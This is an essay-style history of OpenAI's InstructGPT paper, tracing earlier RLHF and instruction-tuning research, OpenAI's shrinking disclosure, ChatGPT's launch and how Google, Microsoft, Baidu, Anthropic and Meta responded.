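None of these models matched the paper's InstructGPT in both training method and base model. The closest in method was text-davinci-003, but OpenAI built it as an improvement on text-davinci-002, which belonged to a newer line of models than GPT-3. It is unclear from the index whether OpenAI mixed in ordinary text during reinforcement learning, as it had for PPO-ptx. According to the index, models trained by the same method may also have learned from different data, so comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 can't isolate the effect of PPO.

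The boundary between FeedME and RLHF is not sharp. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* asked Jan Leike, one of the two team leads on InstructGPT, which models had written the top-rated samples used in FeedME. He answered that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, FeedME would have passed on part of what they had learned. Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained them, so outsiders could not tell whether RLHF or FeedME caused the mode collapse.

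This history weakens one of the paper's claims. Among their lessons for alignment research, Ouyang and colleagues say they "validated alignment techniques from research in the real world", in systems that customers were using in production. Customers were using models trained on the project's human feedback, but the default models hadn't been trained with PPO, unlike the models with the high win rates. The paper reports no win rate for a FeedME model, so readers can't learn from it how well the product performed.

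FeedME would also have been useful to a rival. It is simpler and cheaper to run than PPO, and OpenAI considered the result good enough to make it the default on a paid service. In their list of open questions, Ouyang and colleagues suggest exploring "simpler behavior cloning methods that use a subset of the comparison data", which is close to what OpenAI was already doing. A rival that followed the paper in March 2022 would have built the more complicated system, but would also have been better prepared for the models OpenAI released at the end of the year.

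### Risks from users and from competitors

In a section on broader impacts, Ouyang and colleagues warn that models that are better at following users' intentions are also easier to misuse, for example to write convincing misinformation or abuse. They say developers should deploy language models only with great care, or not at all, in areas including medical diagnosis, law enforcement, political advertising, and decisions about credit, jobs and housing.

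Ouyang and colleagues also discuss who should have access to such models. If a developer open-sources a model, it becomes hard to limit harmful uses without regulation. If only the few organisations that can afford to train large models have access, most people are shut out of the most advanced technology. Selling access through an API lets a company restrict how customers use a model, monitor them, cut off those who misuse it and limit how much text they generate. They acknowledge that this makes the technology less transparent and concentrates power, because the company decides where to draw the line.

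OpenAI had chosen the API, and the section comes closest to explaining why it kept the weights private in the argument about open-sourcing. But all these safeguards apply to people who use OpenAI's models. OpenAI could close a customer's account, but it had no control over a company that read the paper and trained its own model. The section does not discuss what competitors might do with the method.

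Ouyang and colleagues may have published the method because they wanted other developers to use it. They present RLHF as good news because its low alignment tax gives developers less reason to leave highly capable systems unaligned. On this view, a competitor that copies the method makes its models safer, though it also gets a better product.

At least one early reader recommended the paper to "purely capabilities focused folks", meaning people who want more powerful models and have no particular interest in making them safe. One recommendation is little evidence of how many such people read the paper or what they did with it, but it weakens the argument that nobody could have foreseen its use in capabilities work.

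### Disclosure after InstructGPT

OpenAI published much less about its next models. It released ChatGPT with an announcement instead of a research paper. OpenAI briefly described the training there as the InstructGPT method with slight differences in data collection, and gave no dataset sizes or training settings. The InstructGPT paper was still the best public guide to those details, although its figures applied to older models.

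In March 2023, a year after the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI withheld more in its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. It said it had fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF, but not how large the model was, what architecture, hardware and computing power it had used, how it had built the dataset, or the details of the training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

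The InstructGPT paper disclosed several things that OpenAI withheld from the GPT-4 report, including the size of each model, the computing used for the main training runs and the make-up of the human feedback. The earlier paper discussed access in terms of misuse and the concentration of power, while the GPT-4 report explicitly cited competition as a reason for withholding details. OpenAI did not say how much competition and safety each counted. Safety could justify withholding details that would help others build dangerous models, but the same details would help a commercial rival, so outsiders can't separate the two motives by looking at what OpenAI left out.

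The change was also less abrupt than a comparison of the two documents suggests. When OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper, it was already selling models made by an undisclosed method. It had promised a publication on that method but seems never to have released more than the short entry in the model index.

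## What was already public before and alongside the paper

Most of the method behind InstructGPT had been published before March 2022. Ouyang and colleagues write that they follow two earlier OpenAI papers, one mainly on continuing text in a chosen style and the other on summarisation. Those papers had adapted a method for training simulated robots. Ouyang and colleagues call their own work a direct application of RLHF to a broad range of language tasks.

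### Robots and Atari games

Paul Christiano, who led much of this research at OpenAI, first wrote about it in 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on human evaluations. A system may need thousands of hours of practice, and paying someone to judge all of it would cost too much. When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered testing the idea with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

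In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues reduced the human feedback needed by training a reward model. Three of the six authors worked at DeepMind, another AI company. The team showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. The reward model, a neural network, learned to predict these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, where each clip's score was the sum of its predicted rewards. A reinforcement learning algorithm trained the robot or game player to earn more predicted reward, and people then judged clips of its new behaviour.

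With 700 human judgments per task, the robots did nearly as well as those trained on the task's true reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 judgments per game, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, labelers tended to reward any progress toward passing other cars, and the system outperformed one trained on the game's own score. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 judgments collected in under an hour.

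People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari game required about $36 of labeling at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing. This made human judgment affordable, at least for tasks a person could judge in a few seconds.

Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as earlier work by Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, which dealt with far simpler problems. The main contribution of Christiano's team was to make the approach work with deep neural networks and much more complex behaviour.

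They also found that when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Because the reward model had learned only from early play, it gave poor guidance once the play changed. Later projects faced the same problem with text. The 2017 paper links to videos of the results, but its main text doesn't mention any release of code or comparisons.

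### Style and summaries

Christiano wanted to move to language models immediately. In mid-2017, Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype using an older kind of neural network, but the results were not promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around the same time, started a larger team in 2018. Christiano had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018, but the team did not complete its first project until 2019.

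That project was *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues. They used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Their system already had many of InstructGPT's components, including PPO, a KL penalty and a reward model built from a language model. They credit the KL penalty to Jaques and colleagues' work on music in 2017 and dialogue in 2019.

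In the first experiments, the model continued passages from books in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Labelers picked the best of four continuations. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model produced text that labelers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

Summarisation took 60,000 judgments and worked less well. The trained model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers nevertheless preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. They liked summaries that were just the first three sentences of the text even better.

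Copied sentences are usually accurate. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts from the model that copied, they found 26 accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. But they suspected that some labelers were also checking for copying because it was quick. They had told the labelers to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with the labelers only 46% of the time and with each other about 60% of the time.

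"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" attributed some of its labeling problems to collecting labels continuously while the model trained, which made it hard to catch poor labeling in time. It recommended collecting labels in batches so that researchers could check each batch before using it. OpenAI released training code for a smaller version of GPT-2 and some of the human labels.

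Stiennon and colleagues followed that advice in 2020. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often their choices matched the researchers'. When comparing pairs of summaries, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues later managed their own labelers in much the same way.

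The results on Reddit posts anticipated InstructGPT's best-known finding. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback over the original human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of the gain came from the feedback models learning to write longer summaries. After the researchers corrected for length, people still preferred summaries from their 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time.

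Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons along with their code, so from September 2020 an outside team could study both the method and a large set of the human judgments behind it. The comparisons were all about summaries, so a reward model could not learn from them how to judge a story, an advertisement or an answer to a question about history.

Christiano, who had taken over the team after Irving left for DeepMind, writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that by this point the method seemed "production-ready". Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead that work, which became InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, took over his team.

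### RLHF on the full-size GPT-3

OpenAI had also used RLHF on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 before it announced InstructGPT. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Five of the seven authors also worked on the InstructGPT paper.

Summaries of novels are harder to judge than summaries of short posts, because a labeler would have to read the whole book first. Wu and colleagues had software divide each book into sections. The model summarised every section, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. Labelers wrote demonstrations and compared outputs for one step at a time, seeing only the text for that step. Having them read entire books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgment.

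About 5% of the resulting summaries matched the quality of human-written ones. Many others left out important details or missed the wider context. Wu and colleagues released samples of the model's summaries. They saw the project as a test of how people might supervise AI on work too large or difficult to check directly, a more ambitious goal than InstructGPT's.

Three months later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links and quote passages as references. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between answers, and released a set of the comparisons.

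WebGPT's best model was trained only on demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. It wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model selected the highest-scoring one. People preferred the selected answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues also trained a 175-billion-parameter model with PPO. People preferred its answers to those of the model trained only on demonstrations 58% of the time. Picking the best of 64 answers instead raised the figure to 68%, and combining the two methods did not improve it significantly. Nakano and colleagues suggest that many attempts helped because the model could visit more websites and then evaluate what it had found with hindsight.

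The WebGPT results make it harder to argue that PPO was essential to RLHF, since a reward model can improve answers without it. But generating 64 answers to every question is expensive for a company with many customers, whereas most of PPO's added cost comes once, during training. For a paid service like OpenAI's, PPO could still make more financial sense even if it improved answers less.

### Following instructions without human rankings

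Other researchers were teaching language models to follow instructions without a reward model, an approach called instruction tuning. They took public datasets for tasks such as question answering and classification, added a written instruction to each example, and fine-tuned a model on the whole collection. They tested the model on types of tasks they had left out of training.

The main instruction-tuning projects of 2021 included Natural Instructions, FLAN and T0. According to Ouyang and colleagues, this research consistently found that the method improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, with or without worked examples in the prompt. Instruction tuning also needs no new human judgments, since the public datasets already contain the answers. FLAN's collection contained about 1.2 million examples and T0's 96 million.

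By the end of 2021, it was publicly known that fine-tuning could make a model follow written instructions, but it was still unclear which instructions to train on. OpenAI later tested FLAN and T0 and found that public datasets were a poor match for what its customers asked.

Solaiman and Dennison (2021) had already fine-tuned language models on a small set of demonstrations written to reflect particular values, and the models' answers to questions then followed those values more closely. The first stage of InstructGPT applied the same kind of training to a much wider range of requests.

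Google described LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in a paper in January 2022, before the InstructGPT paper appeared. Ouyang and colleagues don't compare LaMDA with InstructGPT.

### Anthropic's assistant

The closest parallel to InstructGPT came from Anthropic. In December 2021, the month before OpenAI announced InstructGPT, Askell, Bai and colleagues published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They set out to build a general assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, the three criteria that OpenAI then adopted.

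The researchers began with a much simpler method than RLHF. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and an assistant, about 4,600 words in total, and placed them before each user's request. The base model then responded as the assistant would. The models often avoided harmful behaviour, even though none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The long prompt tended to reduce the abilities of small models but made little difference to larger ones. The researchers also fine-tuned a model to respond as if the prompt were always there, so they didn't have to include it each time.

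Askell and colleagues then compared imitation with preference models (their name for reward models), using language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Preference models did much better when answers could range from poor to excellent. The two methods did about equally well when an answer could only be right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails a test. Most of what OpenAI's customers wanted, such as stories and advertisements, can vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong, so this result gave other developers a reason to collect rankings.

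They also tried to reduce the number of human comparisons needed by first training the preference model on public data that already reflected people's preferences, including material from Reddit and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. This improved its accuracy most clearly when only a few hundred or a few thousand new comparisons were available. A developer with less money than OpenAI could use the same data to reduce its labeling costs.

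Askell and colleagues expected reinforcement learning against a preference model to outperform imitation on some tasks. They had already built an interface where users chose between two answers, and were using it to collect feedback. Anthropic was therefore gathering the kind of data RLHF needs before OpenAI announced InstructGPT.

In April 2022, about a month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes an assistant trained with RLHF. Anthropic had almost certainly begun the work before the InstructGPT paper came out, because a project of that size would have been hard to start and finish in a month.

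OpenAI had put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training. Anthropic collected a separate set of comparisons for each, and mostly let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. Models trained on both sets were still very helpful and did much less harm.

### How independent the parallel work was

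Many of the people behind Anthropic's work had worked at OpenAI, so it is weaker evidence than it first seems that others would have arrived at InstructGPT's method without OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote the 2017 paper on robots, the 2019 paper on GPT-2 and Anthropic's December 2021 paper. Amanda Askell had worked on InstructGPT itself before she left OpenAI. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that Anthropic should not count as a separate case, because its staff were largely the same people.

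DeepMind wasn't fully independent of OpenAI either. Its researchers had helped develop RLHF in 2017, and Irving brought experience from OpenAI's language-model team when he moved to DeepMind. If DeepMind later used RLHF, that would be weak evidence about whether a company with no connection to OpenAI would have thought of it.

A smaller project is better evidence of independent discovery. In 2019, Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on human ratings of about 2,500 news summaries, then used it to improve a summarisation system through reinforcement learning. People preferred the system's summaries to those of one trained to maximise a standard automatic score. Ziegler and colleagues describe this work as concurrent with their own, and the two papers share no authors. Other researchers had used human feedback as a reward for translation and dialogue.

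The general idea of rewarding a language system for outputs that people like therefore did not depend on OpenAI. It is less certain whether the step from single tasks to a general assistant did, because both teams known to have taken it by April 2022 included people who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. But some of them had left the company and taken their expertise with them, so Anthropic would still have known how to train such a model even if OpenAI had kept the InstructGPT paper private.

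### What the paper added

The table gives the earliest source for each part of the method among these papers and the work they cite.

| Part of the method | Earliest source |
|---|---|
| Learning a reward from human preferences | Akrour and colleagues, 2012, for simple problems; Christiano and colleagues, 2017, with deep neural networks |
| Bradley–Terry formula for training a neural reward model | Christiano and colleagues, 2017; Stiennon and colleagues, 2020, for pairs of texts |
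| KL penalty | Jaques and colleagues, 2017 |
| PPO against a reward model for text | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 |
| Imitating human-written answers before reinforcement learning | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019, as one variant; Stiennon and colleagues, 2020, as the standard method |
| Value function copied from the reward model | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 |
| Fine-tuning on many tasks with written instructions | Natural Instructions, FLAN and T0, 2021 |
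| RLHF on a 175-billion-parameter model | Wu and colleagues, 2021 |
| Helpful, honest and harmless as criteria | Askell and colleagues, 2021 |
| Treating all pairs from one ranking as a single training item | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |
| One small reward model for language models of every size | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |
| Ordinary next-token training mixed into PPO | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |
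| RLHF on customers' prompts for many kinds of task | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |

OpenAI had already used RLHF on models as large as the largest InstructGPT model, for book summaries and web research. WebGPT's main results came from reward models as large as the models whose answers they scored. InstructGPT's smaller, 6-billion-parameter reward model was new, and it made RLHF less expensive for anyone with a large base model.

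PPO-ptx solved a problem that had mattered less in the earlier projects, which was that training on human feedback can make a model worse at other tasks. Users of a model that only summarises Reddit posts won't notice if it gets worse at translating French. OpenAI was selling a general-purpose model, so it had to preserve abilities that the human feedback hardly covered.

The biggest change from OpenAI's earlier RLHF projects was in the prompts. Those projects had each trained on one or a few well-defined tasks, using existing collections of posts, articles, books or questions. Ouyang and colleagues used tens of thousands of prompts that customers had typed for their own purposes. The algorithm needed little alteration, but the labelers had to judge everything from advertisements to requests for career advice, and one reward model had to learn from all their judgments.

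Stiennon and colleagues had already shown that human feedback could matter more than a tenfold increase in model size, but only for summaries. The smallest InstructGPT model beat the full-size GPT-3 on the work that paying customers brought to OpenAI. Labelers rather than customers judged the answers, but this was still much closer to a commercial test than anything in the earlier papers. A company deciding whether to spend money on RLHF may have learned more from this result than from the changes to the algorithm.

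## ChatGPT's launch and how rival companies responded

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost nine months after the InstructGPT paper. Within sixteen weeks, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Anthropic had each opened a chatbot to at least some outside users. The timing suggests that ChatGPT's launch prompted these releases more than the paper did, but the companies could also have spent the nine months building what the paper described.

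### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in the same three stages as InstructGPT but with different inputs. Its base model, from the GPT-3.5 series, finished training in early 2022, roughly two years after the GPT-3 used in the paper.

For the demonstrations, contractors whom OpenAI now called AI trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. A model suggested replies to help them. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue.

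To collect comparisons, OpenAI had trainers chat with the model. It picked one of the model's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. OpenAI repeated this process several times. These rankings depended on everything said earlier in the conversation, whereas most InstructGPT prompts had been single requests. The reward model could learn, for instance, that the right response to "make it shorter" is a shorter version of the previous answer.

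ChatGPT's trainers still ranked one message at a time, so its training did little more to encourage clarifying questions than InstructGPT's had. OpenAI listed as a weakness that its models usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and lead author of the PPO paper, led the work on ChatGPT. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that the dialogue format also made the contractors' job clearer. For the instruction-following models, the task was to complete a text in a nice or helpful way, which he called poorly defined. People already had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation, he said, so the chat model had a more coherent personality. He said it was also better at recognising its own limits.

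OpenAI's launch post illustrates the difference between InstructGPT and ChatGPT with a question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the premise and described how excited he was to be there. ChatGPT responded that Columbus died in 1506, then described what might surprise him if he came now. InstructGPT often made mistakes on questions with false premises, but this is a single example that OpenAI chose. OpenAI published no win rate for ChatGPT against InstructGPT, and no figures for the "substantial reductions" in harmful and untruthful output that it credited to RLHF.

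OpenAI's credits for ChatGPT include at least nine of the InstructGPT paper's twenty authors, among them Long Ouyang, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike.

For the public, the biggest change was access. OpenAI had built its API for developers, and the Playground suited people who wanted to experiment with prompts. ChatGPT was a free web page with a box to type in. Sam Altman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that the company had noticed developers using the Playground simply to chat with its models. This was an early sign of what people might want, and it came from the same page that had supplied InstructGPT's prompts.

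OpenAI's existing models could already do much of what ChatGPT did. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI announced text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model trained with RLHF to follow instructions, on the Monday before the launch. Schulman apparently had this model in mind when he told Patel that an instruction-following model released shortly before ChatGPT would have come "decently close" to it with a chat interface. He said the model was good at writing and poetry but less accurate about facts and its own limits. Leike has said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year.

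Patel also asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman answered that an outsider could have come fairly close if GPT-3.5 was available there. A single round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough, he said, because a model can't easily reproduce text it would never have written itself. The outsider would have needed reinforcement learning or several rounds in which people edited the model's own output. Schulman's answer suggests that skilled readers of the InstructGPT paper could have built something similar in 2022 if they had a strong enough base model and a reason to spend the money.

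### How OpenAI decided to launch

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, an earlier project in which GPT-3 answered questions using a browser. People usually want to ask follow-up questions, so Schulman's team made the next version conversational. They worked on it for most of 2022. In August OpenAI finished training GPT-4, and the first versions fine-tuned to follow instructions impressed the staff so much that, according to Schulman, people forgot about chat for a while.

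The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) draws on interviews with four people who worked on the product. They considered a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, but Schulman argued for keeping it general. OpenAI had good reasons to delay the launch. GPT-4 would make a much better chatbot than GPT-3.5. A chatbot that OpenAI demonstrated at Microsoft's developer conference earlier in 2022 had attracted almost no attention. Galactica, a Meta model for scientific writing, had just gone offline after it produced false research.

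The trial users had mixed reactions. The team shared the prototype with about 50 friends and relatives, and roughly a tenth of them used it every day. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Schulman remembered 30 or 40 testers when he spoke to Kara Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley. He said they "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it".

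Schulman and Altman wanted to release AI to the public early. Altman told Stratechery that releasing GPT-4 and a chat interface together would have felt to the public like a machine passing the Turing test, in which a computer tries to converse well enough to be mistaken for a person. He preferred to introduce the interface first, with the weaker model, and OpenAI still expected to launch GPT-4 in January. Some of the team also wanted to launch early because they worried that competitors would release new chatbots first, according to *New York Times* reporting recounted by The Verge.

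The participants disagree about who decided to release ChatGPT and when. Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, who worked on ChatGPT, told The Verge that Schulman made the final call about two weeks before the end of November. The team then cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to test the system for security problems. Altman remembers saying "Let's do it" himself, and places the decision shortly after Thanksgiving, which fell on 24 November. He was speaking more than two years later and hedged the date, so Fedus and Kim are probably more reliable on the timing. The two accounts may also refer to different decisions, one to prepare a release and another to go ahead with it.

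Doubts about the model lasted until the night before ChatGPT's launch. In a podcast from OpenAI (2025), Mark Chen, its chief research officer, recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions that night. Chen thought Sutskever had found about five of the answers acceptable. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the same podcast that the product launched without a record of past conversations, which the team had expected people to want and which was the first thing users asked for.

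In an OpenAI staff poll that The Verge describes, most guesses at the number of users fell between 10,000 and 50,000, and colleagues called a suggestion of a million wildly optimistic. A November 2023 account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023) mentions a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. According to the same account, many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't realise ChatGPT had launched. Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff to expect no more than one Twitter thread with 5,000 likes.

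These stories mostly come from people who worked at OpenAI, told after ChatGPT had succeeded, when a surprise hit made a better story than a planned one. Altman is a partial exception, since he says he expected it to do well, though not nearly as well as it did. But OpenAI's preparations fit the claim of low expectations. Turley recalled that the company ran out of processors and database connections, and that "nothing was really set up to run a product".

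Schulman told Manke that OpenAI's staff weren't excited about ChatGPT because they had all already seen GPT-4, a better model that outsiders didn't know existed. Most of the public had never used a language model that answered questions directly, so they had a much lower standard of comparison.

### A hundred million users

ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. Most later published figures are outside estimates. In the Reuters article *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, Hu (2023) reported an estimate by the investment bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023. UBS used data from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic. Its estimate for the end of December was 57 million, according to the technology-policy think tank ITIF (2023). TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram two and a half years.

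Estimates of ChatGPT's early user numbers vary widely. In *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, Wodecki (2023) quotes a figure of 123 million from a UBS research note and describes it as both unique visitors and active users. A count of visitors may include the same person twice if they use a phone and a laptop. The Verge puts the number of users two months after the launch at more than 30 million, less than a third of the best-known UBS figure.

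Even 30 million is at least 600 times what most of OpenAI's staff had guessed. For a rival deciding whether to build a chatbot, the difference between 30 million and 100 million hardly mattered. The many error messages saying ChatGPT was at capacity were also public evidence of demand.

### What the other companies did

The table counts days from ChatGPT's release.

| Date in 2023 | Days after launch | Company | Step |
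|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | 54 | Microsoft | Announces a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion |
| 6 February | 68 | Google | Announces Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA |
| 7 February | 69 | Microsoft | Opens a chat version of its search engine, Bing, to a limited group |
| 7 February | 69 | Baidu | Announces Ernie Bot |
| 24 February | 86 | Meta | Offers LLaMA, a set of base models, to researchers |
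| 14 March | 104 | Anthropic | Offers Claude to businesses |
| 16 March | 106 | Baidu | Presents Ernie Bot and admits invited users |
| 21 March | 111 | Google | Opens Bard to people in the United States and Britain |

**Google** had done more work on chatbots than OpenAI's other rivals but had released less of it to the public. Its researchers had published papers on two chatbots, Meena in 2020 and LaMDA in January 2022. They had fine-tuned LaMDA on contractors' ratings of its replies, then used the model's predictions of those ratings to choose among several possible answers. This used human judgment for much the same purpose as RLHF, but without reinforcement learning. DeepMind, which Google's parent company Alphabet also owned, described an RLHF-trained chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022 but did not release it.

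John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, said that Google had hesitated because it didn't think the technology was ready to be a product, according to ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*. He said this after Bard's release, when the explanation made the company look careful rather than slow. Search Engine Land, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports further concerns inside Google about accuracy, safety and missing sources. Executives also worried about website owners, who would get fewer visitors if a chatbot condensed many pages into one paragraph.

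According to Fortune (2023), Google had also suffered bad publicity after pushing out prominent researchers who studied the risks of language models and firing an engineer who published a conversation in which LaMDA claimed to be conscious. These obstacles gave a company with a profitable search engine reasons not to release a chatbot, but none of them was the lack of a training method.

Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT. Quartz, summarising an article in *Wired*, reports that Google gave a team 100 days to build a competitor. Sissie Hsiao, who led the work, described the demand on her team as "quality over speed, but fast". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called Bard "experimental" when he announced it. ITPro cautions that nobody outside Google knows whether the company brought Bard's release forward, although the press had expected it in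 May.

**Microsoft** could use OpenAI's models directly, so it did not need the InstructGPT paper. It had been investing in OpenAI since 2019, and Fortune (2023) puts its January 2023 investment at $10 billion. Altman confirmed to Stratechery that the new Bing ran on GPT-4, five weeks before OpenAI released that model under its own name.

The Bing project seems to have begun before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be. Jordi Ribas, who ran search at Microsoft, wrote in February 2023 that the work began after OpenAI showed the company its next model the previous summer. ChatGPT's success may still have changed the date or scale of the release. Microsoft also had less to lose than Google. Fortune pointed out that Microsoft, as a seller of workplace software, would clearly benefit from tools that write marketing copy or speed up slide presentations, while the benefits to Google were less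 obvious.

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, had trained language models called Ernie since 2019, including one with 260 billion parameters announced in December 2021. It also had research models for conversation. When Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023, its chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, listed supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback among the techniques behind it. Robin Li, the chief executive, admitted the product was not perfect and said Baidu was presenting it because the market wanted it.

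Anthropic had a working assistant well before ChatGPT came out. In March 2023 it said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it changed course because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. By that reasoning, a release in 2022 would have shown the world something new and might have encouraged others to hurry, while a release in 2023 would do much less of either. ChatGPT had removed a reason to hold Claude back, and any commercial reasons to sell it remained.

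**Meta** is the weakest example of a response. It had put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on the web in August 2022 and Galactica in November, so it was already willing to release language models. LLaMA was a set of base models, not an assistant. Meta's researchers estimated that they used 2,048 processors for about five months to develop it, so they began before ChatGPT appeared. A clearer reaction came on 27 February 2023, when Mark Zuckerberg announced a new product group for generative AI.

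Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued in January that ChatGPT's techniques were not particularly innovative. He said Google and Meta had not released something similar because they had a lot to lose if their systems made things up. He had an interest in denying that his company was behind, but his explanation fits the reasons reported from Google.

### Testing the two explanations

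The InstructGPT paper may have led to the rush of chatbot releases in early 2023 by giving rivals a method they lacked. If so, they would have started work in the spring of 2022 and released their chatbots when they were ready. Alternatively, the rush may have started because ChatGPT showed that people wanted such a product. In that case, companies would have moved quickly after the launch and used whatever models they already had.

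Events in the nine months after the paper favour the second explanation. Anyone could read the method in March 2022, yet none of the five companies released a general-purpose assistant to the public before ChatGPT. Meta came closest, but it built BlenderBot 3 for open-ended conversation and Galactica for scientific writing. Companies could still have been developing assistants without releasing them, however. Sparrow existed for months outside public view. Even with its own data, software and experienced staff, OpenAI took most of 2022 to turn a new base model into ChatGPT, so a rival that began from the paper in March might not have finished by November.

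The quick responses also leave open the possibility that a company learned from ChatGPT that it needed an assistant, then used the published method to make one in time. Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, and Baidu presented Ernie Bot after 106 days. Google's 68 days were far too few to plan and train a large base model from nothing, but fine-tuning an existing one takes much less work. InstructGPT needed only a small fraction of the computing used for GPT-3, and the contractors' work came to about three months.

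Google described LaMDA before the InstructGPT paper came out, which is good evidence that it could make a fluent chatbot without that paper. But LaMDA doesn't show that Google had an unreleased equivalent of ChatGPT. Schulman told Patel that the examples in Google's papers looked more suited to entertainment, with the model adopting a persona, than to practical jobs such as reorganising a programmer's code. He was judging a competitor by its publications and may have underrated its internal work. When Google said that LaMDA powered Bard, it didn't say how its engineers had retrained the model in the year between the LaMDA paper and the announcement, or whether they had borrowed anything from OpenAI.

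Claude is better evidence that a company could have the method and a general assistant without releasing the assistant. Anthropic trained the first version at about the time the InstructGPT paper appeared. But several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so Claude isn't evidence that companies without such people already knew what to do. The delay also doesn't prove that Anthropic would have kept Claude private indefinitely. It was a young company that would need money for larger models, and OpenAI's plan to launch a GPT-4 chatbot in January would soon have narrowed the gap anyway.

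OpenAI's internal forecasts are stronger evidence that the launch revealed a demand for chatbots that the paper could not. OpenAI knew what its customers typed, had watched them chat in the Playground and had tested the product with dozens of people, yet its staff still expected fewer than 50,000 users. An outsider was unlikely to foresee 100 million from the paper's win rates, which compare two answers but don't measure how many people want either. Learning that tens of millions of people would use a chatbot within two months was valuable to every company with a language model, including those that had nothing to learn about training.

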